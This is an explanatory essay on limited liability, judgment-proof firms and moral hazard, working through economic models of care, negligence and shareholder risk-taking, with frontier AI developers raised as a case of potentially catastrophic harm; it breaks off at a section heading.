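# Limited liability, moral hazard and firms that build potentially catastrophic technologies

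## What limited liability is and why it may encourage risk

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders cannot lose more than they invested in a company. If someone buys $100 of shares and the company collapses owing a billion dollars, the shareholder loses at most the $100, because creditors can take the company's assets but not the shareholder's house. Almost all business corporations now work this way, and the rule makes it much easier for them to raise money from people who will never meet the managers or each other.

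Under limited liability, when a company does more damage than it can pay for, the people it harmed bear the rest, and owners who know this have less reason to prevent the damage. Lawyers and economists have debated for decades how much this matters, mostly with chemical plants, oil tankers and taxis in mind. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* (2026) adds newer activities, including virus laboratories, climate manipulation and artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a hard case because there is no agreed upper limit on the harm their systems might do.

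### The problem in one example

A hypothetical haulage company owns one truck and carries explosives to quarries. Its only shareholder put in $300,000, which is also what the company is worth, and has a house worth $400,000. If the truck blew up in a town, it would do $5 million of damage. The company is therefore judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it would be liable for. Shavell (1986) analysed such cases mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Catastrophic harm here means harm larger than the assets of the firm that causes it, so $5 million of damage is catastrophic for the haulage company but a minor expense for an oil company.

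The owner chooses a level of care and a level of activity. Care is what the company spends or does to make an accident less likely or less severe, such as training the driver or going round the town instead of through it. The activity level is whether the company hauls explosives instead of, say, gravel, and how much. After an accident, courts may apply one of two rules. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

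Suppose that going round the town costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The detour prevents $25,000 of expected damage a year (0.5 per cent of $5 million), so it is worth taking. But the company can lose only $300,000, so under strict liability the detour reduces its owner's expected loss by only $1,500 a year, and the owner sends the truck through the town. This is moral hazard, taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

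The calculation changes if the haulier has good contracts for years ahead, because its owner then has more to lose from bankruptcy. Economists call the future profits a firm loses in bankruptcy its franchise value. In this example, franchise value would have to exceed $3.7 million for the detour to be worth its cost.

A government that wants the truck to go round the town can use ex ante instruments, such as permits, tests, insurance premiums and a tax on each risky trip, which apply before any explosion. It can also use ex post instruments, such as damages and fines, which apply afterwards but are ineffective against a company with no money left.

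### Three different limits

The townspeople might not recover their $5 million for three separate reasons, which people often confuse. First, limited liability protects shareholders, so the townspeople cannot claim the owner's house. Second, the company is insolvent, with only $300,000 to pay them. Third, there may be a liability cap, a statutory limit on what an injurer must pay, such as a law that no haulier owes more than $1 million for an accident. A cap protects even a rich company that could pay in full, but repealing it would not help people hurt by a company too poor to pay more than the cap.

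Limited liability matters most where the owners are rich and the company is poor. Without it, the haulier's owner would stand to lose $700,000, including the house. The detour would then save $3,500 a year, still far less than it costs. Personal bankruptcy would protect the owner from the rest of the bill. As the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman write in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), unlimited liability "merely pushes back the limits". Now suppose that the haulier is a subsidiary of a mining group worth $1 billion. Without limited liability, the group would face the whole $5 million bill, and it would pay for the detour. Many subsidiaries are poor companies with rich owners. LoPucki argues that even the largest businesses increasingly run their dangerous operations through subsidiaries with little capital, and take the profits out as dividends before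 anything goes wrong.

### Who can charge for the risk

A bank considering a loan to the haulier knows the company may fail. It can ask for higher interest, take the truck as security, write limits on risky conduct into the loan, demand the owner's personal guarantee, or refuse the loan and buy government bonds instead. Suppliers and employees can protect themselves in some of these ways if they understand the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) argue in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that limited liability shifts no uncompensated cost to creditors of this kind, because the company pays in advance for its freedom to take risks.

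The people in the town have no such chance. They are involuntary creditors, meaning that the company would owe them money although they never agreed to deal with it. They cannot inspect its accounts before the explosion or charge it for the risk it imposes on them. The owner alone decides how much property to leave in the company for them to claim, and can leave very little. LoPucki notes that no general American law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance. Borrowing further reduces what victims can collect, because secured lenders are paid before accident victims in an American bankruptcy. If the haulier borrows $200,000 against the truck and pays the money out to its owner, the victims have $100,000 left to claim.

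Critics and defenders of limited liability agree that it is easier to justify for debts that arise from contracts than for harm to people who never chose to deal with the company. Hansmann and Kraakman, its best-known critics, would keep it for contract debts. Easterbrook and Fischel, its best-known defenders, call the loss to involuntary creditors "a real cost". Some cases fall in between, such as workers and customers whom a company injures after they chose to deal with it. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether these people could have judged the risk beforehand and refused it.

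### The defence of the rule

Easterbrook and Fischel defend limited liability for large public companies, where thousands of people supply the money and a few others run the business. They argue that without limited liability, a shareholder could lose everything and would have to watch the managers closely. That shareholder would also have to watch the other shareholders, because the poorer they were, the more of any unpaid debt would fall on whoever still had money. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so it would have no single market price, and takeovers, which push managers to perform well, would become harder.

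Limited liability also lets investors reduce their risk by diversifying. An investor with small stakes in a hundred companies can absorb the failure of one. Without limited liability, any one failure could cost the investor their entire wealth, so owning shares in more companies would increase the danger. Investors would hold few shares, and managers would turn down risky projects that were worth doing, such as new products.

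None of this shows that accident victims should bear the loss, and for them Easterbrook and Fischel rely on insurance. Managers cannot spread their careers across many companies, so they want their own to survive and will often buy more liability cover than it has capital. The insurer then charges for risk, as a lender would. This argument is strong for a fleet of trucks but weakens as the possible harm grows, as Easterbrook and Fischel concede. Insurers exclude very large losses and may decline risks that strike many clients at once. A firm facing huge claims may also find it cheaper to pay its managers extra and keep its capital small than to insure. An underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that, outside specialist markets, no corporation could buy more than $400 million to $500 million of liability cover. Most of the 500 largest American firms bought less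 than $200 million.

Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that companies and lenders could easily contract for greater shareholder liability, and that in large firms they do not, which suggests that limited liability is efficient. This is good evidence about lenders but poor evidence about accident victims, who had no part in those contracts. Verstein, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives another reason for doubt. American states compete for incorporation fees, so they gain by widening limited liability while victims bear the losses.

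The size of that cost remains uncertain. Easterbrook and Fischel wrote in 1985 that the data to measure it did not exist. LoPucki cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Simkovic that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about a fifth of American GDP. That total covers the whole economy and does not show how much of the shifting would stop without limited liability.

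### The challenge, and the trouble with collecting

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders be liable for harm to outsiders in proportion to their holdings. Suppose a fire at a hotel does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. An investor with 5 per cent of the shares would owe $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule in partnerships, the same investor might owe the full $200 million if the other owners had nothing.

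The proportional rule removes much of the traditional case for limited liability. Shareholders need not care how rich the others are. A share has roughly the same expected value for everyone, so it can trade at one price, and investors can still spread their risks. Shares in dangerous companies would fall in price, but Hansmann and Kraakman see that as the purpose of the reform, because managers who care about the share price would then have to care about accidents too.

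Companies can operate without full limited liability, as several historical cases show. By 1844 England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies with unlimited liability, some with thousands of shareholders. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings from 1849 until 1931, without evident damage to its industry, and until the 1930s most states made bank shareholders liable beyond their investment. These cases provide little evidence about safety, because accident claims large enough to ruin a company were rare at the time.

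The harder objections concern collection. Shareholders might sell as soon as they heard of a disaster, so Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. They thought that most shareholders could pay. They guessed that even a catastrophic judgment would seldom be more than five times a public company's value. At five times, an investor with $5,000 of its shares in a $100,000 portfolio would lose $25,000. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, objected that no single American state could impose the rule, because its courts have limited power over people elsewhere, though Congress could.

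Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that under unlimited liability, shares in the most dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts cannot reach: people abroad, holders too small to be worth suing, and funds set up for the purpose. Other investors would use options and similar contracts to get the same returns without the liability. The idea was plausible. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves quote a 1990 newspaper report of a Texas oil trader who offered to own refiners' cargoes while they were at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel, and to move to Switzerland with his family to keep his assets away from American courts.

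Grundfest had accepted the policy case for the sake of argument and attacked only its enforcement. In reply, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) said in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* that judges could treat disguised shares as shares, and that Congress could send all the claims to one court and charge collection costs to shareholders who refused to pay. They admitted that investors abroad were the most difficult problem. For risky industries, they suggested that perhaps 60 per cent of the shares should be held by investors whom American courts could reach, unless the company carried very heavy insurance. They did not claim to have settled the matter, and allowed that the scheme might not be worth its costs.

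LoPucki has now reopened the debate with a narrower plan, which builds on a 2002 proposal by the law professor Nina Mendelson. It would remove limited liability from those who control a company but not from ordinary investors. LoPucki expects that victims could usually collect through a single lawsuit, whereas proportional liability might require thousands. The plan would also bar controllers who leave judgments unpaid from doing business in the United States. It is easier to enforce than proportional liability, but it is open to an objection that Hansmann and Kraakman made to every partial reform, which is that owners will arrange their affairs to fall just outside the rule. Their example was a parent that holds 49 per cent of a company and still runs it. LoPucki's test covers control in any form, so it should apply to that parent, though courts would still have to decide who controls a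 company.

### When courts look through the company

Judges already set limited liability aside in some cases, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Easterbrook and Fischel compared this to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled", but they also found a rough logic in it. Courts pierce the veil almost only when a company has a handful of owners or when the aim is to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary. In those cases, limited liability does little to help investors diversify but greatly encourages risk-taking.

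In cases that reach court, judges pierce the veil more often than the comparison with lightning suggests. *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports two surveys of court decisions, in which judges pierced the veil in about 32 per cent and 49 per cent of cases. Those are cases that someone thought worth fighting, so the rates are a poor guide to an accident victim's chances. Gevurtz, in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil*, examined over 300 decisions that pierced the veil. In around three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's assets.

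Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh analyzed the text of more than 16,000 opinions and found that judges do give weight to thin capital, meaning that a company had too little money (*Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). LoPucki stresses that thin capital is not enough by itself to make an owner liable. In 1966, New York's highest court refused to hold the owner of a group of tiny taxi companies liable, though each carried only the minimum insurance that state law required. The Supreme Court tightened the test for parent companies in a 1998 pollution case. Akey and Appel explain in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that some lower courts had made parents pay to clean up a subsidiary's site merely because they were able to control the subsidiary, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach. The owner of the explosives truck would therefore probably keep the house unless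 there was also fraud or asset stripping.

Two questions remain. Does limited liability make firms take more risk than they would if their owners were liable for all the harm? And does it still matter when the harm is many times larger than the fivefold excess Hansmann and Kraakman had in mind, so that no owner could pay for it anyway?

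## The basic model of a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes

The haulier's owner could only choose whether to send the truck round the town or through it. Most firms can choose how much care to take, such as how many inspectors to hire or how long to test a product. Shavell modelled this wider choice and found that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might do takes too little care and takes up dangerous activities too readily. Later work builds on both results.

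John Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), a comment in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, had already analysed defendants who escape paying. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) dates the formal literature from both Summers and Shavell. Summers's model is simpler than Shavell's because its firms care only about average outcomes and cannot buy liability insurance. Shavell credits Summers with the point that a firm's inability to pay weakens a negligence rule less than it weakens strict liability.

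### How much care is best

More care is not always better, because care costs money and each further precaution usually achieves less than the one before. Economists therefore look for the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. Shavell (2002) gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. An accident would do harm of 100, and its probability is 15 per cent if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10 per cent, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 per cent. The total cost is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best even though high care is safer.

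Now suppose the injurer has assets of only 50. It can never pay more than that, so its own total is 7.5 with no care, 8 with moderate care and 10 with high care. It therefore takes no care, even though it could pay for half the harm.

The general version needs three symbols. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible:

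x + p(x)H

At the best level of care, x*, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. With any less care, another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, so it would be worth spending. This condition is written −p′(x*)H = 1, where −p′(x*) is how much the next dollar of care reduces the probability of an accident and H is the harm an accident would cause.

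Under strict liability, a firm rich enough to pay H faces this same sum as its own costs, so it chooses the best level of care. A firm whose assets, A, are smaller than H can lose only A. It minimises a different sum:

x + p(x)A

This firm stops spending on care where −p′(x)A = 1. Because A is smaller than H, the firm requires a larger reduction in risk from each dollar than it would if it could pay for all the harm. Early precautions reduce the risk by more than later ones, so the firm stops too soon. The richer the firm, the more care it takes, until its assets reach H. A firm with very few assets doesn't find even the first dollar of care worth spending.

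As long as an accident would bankrupt the firm, its expected cost does not depend on the size of the harm, H, so it would take the same care if H were a trillion dollars.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real firm. A company plans to run a hazardous plant for a year. An accident would do $10 billion of harm, and the company has assets of $1 billion. For scale, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion. With x in millions of dollars, the probability of an accident is:

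p(x) = 0.02·exp(−x/5)

If the company spends nothing on care, it has a 2 per cent chance of an accident. Every $3.5 million it spends halves that chance.

The best level of care is where the next $1 million spent on it reduces expected harm by $1 million. That spending lowers the probability of an accident by 0.004·exp(−x/5), and an accident does $10,000 million of harm, so the best level satisfies 40·exp(−x/5) = 1. This gives x = 5 ln 40, or about $18.4 million. The probability of an accident is then 0.05 per cent.

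The company does the same calculation with 1,000, the most it can lose, in place of 10,000. It spends 5 ln 4, or about $6.9 million, on care, which leaves a probability of 0.5 per cent. The company has saved $11.5 million on care and added $45 million of expected harm. At that level of spending, another dollar of care would prevent $10 of expected harm but save the company only $1.

The risk is ten times what it should be, and the harm is ten times the company's assets. These two ratios are always equal with this formula, so a company with a twentieth of the assets it needs would run twenty times the best level of risk, provided it still took some care. Under a different formula, in which the company had to double its spending to halve the risk, the risk would be the square root of ten, or about three, times the best level. A company that can't pay for all the harm takes too much risk in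 any activity where care has diminishing returns, but the size of the excess depends on how quickly care reduces risk, which is often unknown.

Shavell assumes that care takes effort but not money, so it leaves the firm's assets untouched. Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that when care costs money, every dollar a firm spends on it is a dollar that victims cannot claim later, which can lead the firm to take more care. This effect is negligible in the example, changing the company's spending by about $10,000. Van 't Veld and colleagues argue that it disappears if a firm pays its spare cash to shareholders as dividends.

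### Why the firm takes on too many dangerous projects

The company must also decide whether to run the plant at all. It compares the plant's profit, before the costs of care and accidents, with the costs it expects to bear. It expects to bear about $11.9 million, made up of $6.9 million for care and $5 million for the expected loss of its assets (0.5 per cent of $1 billion). The true cost is about $56.9 million, because it includes all of the expected harm, which is $50 million.

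If the plant would earn $20 million, the company expects to gain about $8 million by running it, but the expected loss to everyone together, including the company, is about $37 million. Even with the best care, the plant would cost $23.4 million in care and expected harm, which is more than it would earn, so nobody should run it.

A plant that would earn $40 million would be worth running with the best level of care, for a net gain of about $16.6 million. With the care that the company actually takes, it produces a net loss of about $16.9 million. A regulator could prevent that loss by banning the plant, but would do better to make the company spend $18.4 million on care. The $20 million plant, by contrast, is not worth running at any level of care.

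Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. It may build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, only because it cannot lose more than its $100 million. It may then spend too little on the station's safety. Rules about safety equipment would help with the underspending but would leave the utility too willing to choose nuclear power over coal, since it would still not pay the full cost of accidents that happen despite the equipment.

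Full insurance would lead the company in the example to take the best care, provided the insurer could observe that care and charged a fair premium. The company's costs would rise from $11.9 million to $23.4 million a year, and most of the premium would pay for harm that it would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about average outcomes will never buy such cover, and that a firm that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are above a certain level. Easterbrook and Fischel expected managers to insure their firms because they fear for their jobs. In this example, that fear would have to outweigh an extra $11.5 million a year in costs to the owners.

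### Why negligence can do better

Under strict liability, taking care makes an accident less likely, but the firm still loses everything if one happens. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the law requires owes nothing after an accident. Firms that could not pay for the harm therefore gain more from taking care under negligence than under strict liability, and some of them will take full care.

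Suppose courts require the best level of care, which costs $18.4 million. A company that complies pays only that amount, while one that does not comply faces the same costs as under strict liability. Each company chooses the cheaper option. Miceli and Segerson write the threshold as the level of assets at which the two costs are equal. In this example, measured in millions of dollars, not complying costs 5 ln(A/250) + 5 and complying costs 5 ln 40. The two are equal when the company's assets, A, are H/e, where H is the harm and e is about 2.718. Companies therefore take the required care once their assets reach about 37 per cent of the harm, or $3.7 billion.

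| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Risk under strict liability | Care under negligence | Risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | none | 2% | none | 2% |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million | 0.5% | $6.9 million | 0.5% |
| $3 billion | $12.4 million | 0.17% | $12.4 million | 0.17% |
| $4 billion | $13.9 million | 0.125% | $18.4 million | 0.05% |
| $10 billion | $18.4 million | 0.05% | $18.4 million | 0.05% |

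Switching to a negligence rule does not change the behavior of the company with $1 billion. Complying would cost it $18.4 million, and it expects carelessness to cost it only $11.9 million. A negligence rule makes firms more careful if they could pay for much of the harm, but it leaves the poorest firms as careless as before.

The company with $1 billion would take more care if courts required less, because it would meet any standard that cost less than $11.9 million. If courts required $11 million of care, the risk would fall from 0.5 per cent to 0.22 per cent. But courts would have to set a lower standard for poorer companies, which would give owners another reason to keep their companies poor.

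Negligence also has a weakness that strict liability lacks. A company that complies does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so even a rich company ignores the $5 million of expected harm when it decides whether to run the plant. It will run any plant that earns more than $18.4 million, although the true cost is $23.4 million. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the problem grows with the harm that remains after proper care. Negligence is the usual rule for accidents, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. That makes sense if the main worry is that too many people will take up the activity, but less sense if those people are too poor to pay.

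### What the court has to know

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, as Shavell explains, it must also determine how much care the firm took and how much would have been best. For the plant, the court would have to know how quickly spending on safety reduces the probability of an accident. It might learn this from the records of many similar plants, but no such records exist for the first plant of its kind.

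If companies can predict that a court will set the wrong standard of care, they will usually follow it. Suppose the court requires $10 million of care when $18.4 million would be best. Even a company that could pay the whole $10 billion in damages will then spend only $10 million, leaving a risk of 0.27 per cent. Under strict liability, the same company would spend $18.4 million and reduce the risk to 0.05 per cent. When companies cannot predict the court's mistakes, they tend to take more care than is best, in case the court requires it.

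Some kinds of care are also hard for a court to observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example). A court cannot include this kind of care in its standard, so negligence gives nobody a reason to take it. Strict liability does, because anything that prevents accidents saves the injurer money, whether or not a court could have observed it. The advantage of negligence for firms with too few assets is therefore greatest where good practice is well understood and leaves a record, such as fitting a particular valve, and smaller where safety depends on judgement and attention.

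The advantage of the negligence rule also depends on whether a careless firm has to pay for every accident. In the model it does, but in real cases it can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that in Shavell's model this defence removes the rule's whole advantage. If the company with assets of $4 billion is careless, it expects to spend $13.9 million on care and lose $5 million in accidents, a total of $18.9 million, so it prefers to comply for $18.4 million. But two in five of those accidents would have happened anyway. If the company does not have to pay for them, carelessness costs it only $16.9 million, so it goes back to being careless.

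This objection assumes that courts can tell which accidents care would have prevented, or can reduce the damages to match. A large explosion may destroy the evidence, and a court may then ask only whether carelessness was more likely than not the cause. If the company spent $13.9 million on care, it would have to pay after every accident, since three in five of its accidents would be due to carelessness. But it could avoid liability by spending about $15.0 million, which would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, twice the level with full care. Carelessness would then cause only half of its accidents, which is not enough to make it liable. The company would stop there rather than spend $18.4 million, so this test restores only about a quarter of the care that the defence removes.

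### How shareholders gain from risk itself

In Shavell's model, the firm gains nothing from the danger itself and leaves it in place only to save money. Jensen and Meckling described a different mechanism, in which owners prefer a project because its results are more uncertain. Writing about debt in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (1976), they asked why nobody sets up a large company with $10,000 of their own money and $100 million of loans. They answered that the owner would choose projects with a huge payoff and little chance of success, because the owner would keep most of the gain if the project succeeded, while the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

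Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million, due in a year, and must choose between a steady project and a risky one. Each is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The figures below are again illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Company's value if it goes well | Company's value if it goes badly | Average value | Lenders' average share | Shareholders' average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
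| Steady | 130 | 110 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Risky | 200 | 20 | 110 | 60 | 50 |

The steady project always leaves enough to repay the lenders. If the risky project goes badly, the lenders get only $20 million and the shareholders get nothing. The shareholders would also get nothing if the company were worth $99 million, so they care a great deal about the $100 million they keep if the project goes well, but not about how bad the bad outcome is.

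The risky project is worth $10 million less than the steady one, but it raises the value of the shares by $30 million. The lenders lose $40 million, of which $30 million goes to the shareholders and $10 million is wasted.

Financial economists describe the shareholders' position as a call option, a right but not a duty to buy something at a fixed price. Here the shareholders can "buy" the company from its lenders by repaying the $100 million. They will do so if the company is worth more than that, and otherwise they will walk away, as limited liability allows. An option becomes more valuable when the future value of the underlying asset becomes more uncertain, because the holder gains if the value rises but does not bear the losses if it falls. Jensen and Meckling used this comparison to explain the incentive, but noted that the standard option-pricing formula does not strictly apply because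 it takes the company's total value as given, while the owner's choice of project changes it.

The temptation depends on how much the company owes. If its debt were $20 million, the shareholders would get an average of $100 million from the steady project and $90 million from the risky one, so they would choose the steady one. In this example, they would prefer the risky project only if the debt exceeded $40 million. A company that has little reason to gamble while plenty of its own money is at stake may therefore become reckless after losses have used up most of that money.

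If lenders expect the company to choose the risky project, they will lend only $60 million in return for a promise of $100 million (ignoring interest). The owner then has $60 million in cash and shares worth $50 million, or $110 million altogether. An owner who could convince the lenders that the company would choose the steady project would have $120 million. The owner who can't convince them is $10 million worse off, and so has a reason to accept audits and loan terms that restrict what the company can do. These measures only partly solve the problem. According to Jensen and Meckling, terms that protected lenders completely would have to cover most of the company's operations, and the lenders would almost have to run it themselves.

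Economists disagreed from the start about how often owners act on this temptation. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had published a similar numerical example in 1972, but thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice because good investments usually help both shareholders and lenders. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle how important the conflict was, and that owners can sometimes gain from a project that lowers the company's total value.

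Accident victims are in a worse position than these lenders. Consider a chemical company with no debts that will be worth $120 million if it keeps its present process. A new process would make it worth $160 million, but would bring a 10 per cent chance of an accident that did $1 billion of harm. After an accident, the victims would take the whole company and the shareholders would have nothing. With the new process, the shares are worth $144 million on average (90 per cent of $160 million), which is $24 million more than before. Once the harm is counted, the total value falls from $120 million to $60 million ($160 million minus average harm of $100 million). The victims' uncompensated loss is $84 million on average.

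The owner in Jensen and Meckling's example got a smaller loan because of his temptation to take risks. The chemical company's owners bear no such loss for theirs, because its future victims are involuntary creditors. An investor will pay $144 million for the shares, since limited liability protects the new owner too. If the company did borrow, its lenders would charge for the risk to their own money, but they would have no reason to charge for harm beyond what the company could ever pay.

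## When the effect weakens, reverses or grows

In Shavell's model, a firm takes care through effort rather than spending, can lose only its current assets, and does nothing to shield those assets from victims' claims. Real firms differ on each point. Some of these differences make firms more careful than the model predicts, occasionally too careful, and others make them less careful.

### When victims pay for part of the care

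A firm that hires inspectors spends money that victims could otherwise claim after an accident. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, its owner would have kept that money only if no accident happened. With an accident probability of p, a dollar of care therefore costs the owner 1 − p dollars on average, and victims pay the rest. Shavell (2005) writes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that "care effectively becomes cheaper". *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that such a firm may take too much care instead of too little, and that a richer firm may take less care than a poorer one.

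A firm with assets A that spends x on care now minimises x + p(x)(A − x). It stops spending where −p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x), while the best level of care satisfies −p′(x)H = 1. The firm has less to lose than H, which discourages care, but it also pays less than a full dollar for each dollar of care. It takes more than the best level of care only if paying for that level would leave it with more than (1 − p)H, which means it must be able to pay for almost all the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) show in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that a poor firm may take less care than it would if care took only effort, because money spent on care leaves it with less to lose in an accident. This happens when the firm would spend more on care than it expects to pay victims.

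Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm and has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and that each $17.3 million spent on care halves that chance. The best policy is to spend $17.3 million and accept a 25 per cent chance. A firm with $115 million would spend $21.6 million, and any firm with between about $92 million and $120 million would spend too much. A firm with slightly more than $120 million would spend only $17.3 million, because it would rather stay solvent than pay for the extra care.

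These accidents are very frequent, whereas at the hazardous plant in the previous section, the best level of care leaves a 0.05 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident. Only a company whose assets fell within a $5 million range just above $10 billion would take too much care there, and it would overspend by at most about $2,500. The effect therefore offers no protection against rare catastrophes. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, likewise conclude that excess care requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter.

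### Preventing accidents and limiting their damage

Care can reduce the harm an accident does, as lifeboats, seat belts and containment buildings do, but the incentive to take this kind of care is much weaker than the incentive to make an accident less likely. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a firm with assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If the firm takes less care and the harm rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, the firm gains nothing from reducing the harm unless it can reduce it enough to survive.

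A firm may forgo a worthwhile precaution even if it would reduce the harm from an accident to an amount the firm could pay in full. Imagine a plant with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm. A containment building costing $20 million a year would reduce the harm to $5 billion, which prevents $45 million of expected harm a year. A company with $10 billion expects to lose $10 million a year without the building (0.1 per cent of $10 billion) and $25 million a year with it ($20 million for the building plus 0.1 per cent of $5 billion), so it does not build.

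Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a firm takes a precaution that limits damage only if its assets are at least the harm that would remain, plus the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of an accident. The rarer the accident, the more assets the firm needs. Here it needs $5 billion plus $20 billion, or $25 billion. If the accident were half as likely, it would need $45 billion, although the building would still be worth its cost.

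Many firms can both make accidents less likely and reduce the harm accidents do. A shipping company can buy radar, which prevents collisions, and lifeboats, which save people afterwards. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that it may buy no lifeboats and more radar than is best, even if it would have been solvent with the right amount of each. The company would then look unusually careful to someone who saw only the radar.

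### What owners lose besides the firm's assets

In bankruptcy, owners also lose the firm's franchise value, which is the profit it would have earned later. If that value is V, the owner of the hazardous plant stands to lose A + V and spends on care until −p′(x)(A + V) = 1. With assets of $1 billion and a franchise value of $3 billion, the owner would spend $13.9 million on care instead of $6.9 million, and the risk would fall from 0.5 per cent to 0.125 per cent. If A + V exceeded the harm, the owner would take too much care, to protect profits that a competitor might earn if the firm went bankrupt.

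Banks provide some evidence. In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) found that between 1986 and 1994, banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk with their portfolios. Their franchise value came partly from protection against competition. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz use a model to show how competition can erode franchise value and make gambling more attractive. Competition among AI developers could do the same. Requiring banks to hold more capital has two opposing effects in this model, because it puts more of the owners' money at risk but also reduces future profits.

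Franchise value does least to restrain risk-taking when a firm is already failing. Gan (2004) describes troubled lenders that played safe to recover if they had good investment opportunities and gambled if they had few. *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a Bank of England working paper, similarly predicts that a moderately weak bank will be cautious to protect its future profits. Outside banking, Ohlrogge's *Down the Tubes* (2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt and found that their releases of water pollution above permitted limits rose by 50 per cent as bankruptcy approached.

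Taking care can threaten a struggling firm's survival because it costs money the firm may need to pay its bills. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm may fail because of an accident or poor profits. The wish to survive makes the firm more careful, possibly too careful, if accidents are the main danger, but if the main danger is poor profits, the firm takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

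Reputation deters accidents best when the victims are customers. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so it has a reason to prevent crashes beyond the damages it would owe. People living near a chemical plant may never have bought anything from it, so they can't respond to an accident by buying elsewhere. A firm's accident can also damage the reputation of its whole industry, and the firm bears only part of that loss. If the accident bankrupts the firm, its lost reputation is part of its lost franchise value and shouldn't be counted twice.

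Franchise value and reputation reduce the gap between what owners can lose and the harm they can do, but neither grows with the size of the harm.

### Managers with careers to protect and bonuses to earn

An owner who dislikes risk and has everything invested in one firm will take more care than the basic model predicts. Shareholders with small stakes in many firms have little reason to take extra care, but their managers may be cautious because they fear losing their jobs. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argue that this caution can offset the owners' appetite for risk when managers do not simply do what owners want. Managers may also lose more than their current jobs. *Closure Rules, Market Power*, a study of bank regulation, notes that failed banks' managers are typically barred from the business. The threat of prison can deter even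 a manager with no money, though prosecutors would have to prove that the manager was personally at fault.

Owners can overcome a manager's caution by paying for success. The chemical company in the previous section could adopt a new process that would raise its value from $120 million to $160 million but bring a 10 per cent chance of a ruinous accident. If an accident would cost the manager a career worth $2 million, a manager on a fixed salary expects to lose $200,000 by adopting the process and refuses. If the owners promise 1 per cent of any increase in the company's value, the manager expects a bonus of $360,000 and adopts it.

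When accidents are rarer, the manager's expected career loss is smaller and the expected bonus is slightly larger. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and the expected bonus rises to $396,000. Managers may also leave before an accident happens. At a plant with a 0.5 per cent yearly risk, a manager who stays for four years has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research showing that managers often resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits, and that people may treat very small probabilities as zero.

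### Keeping assets away from victims

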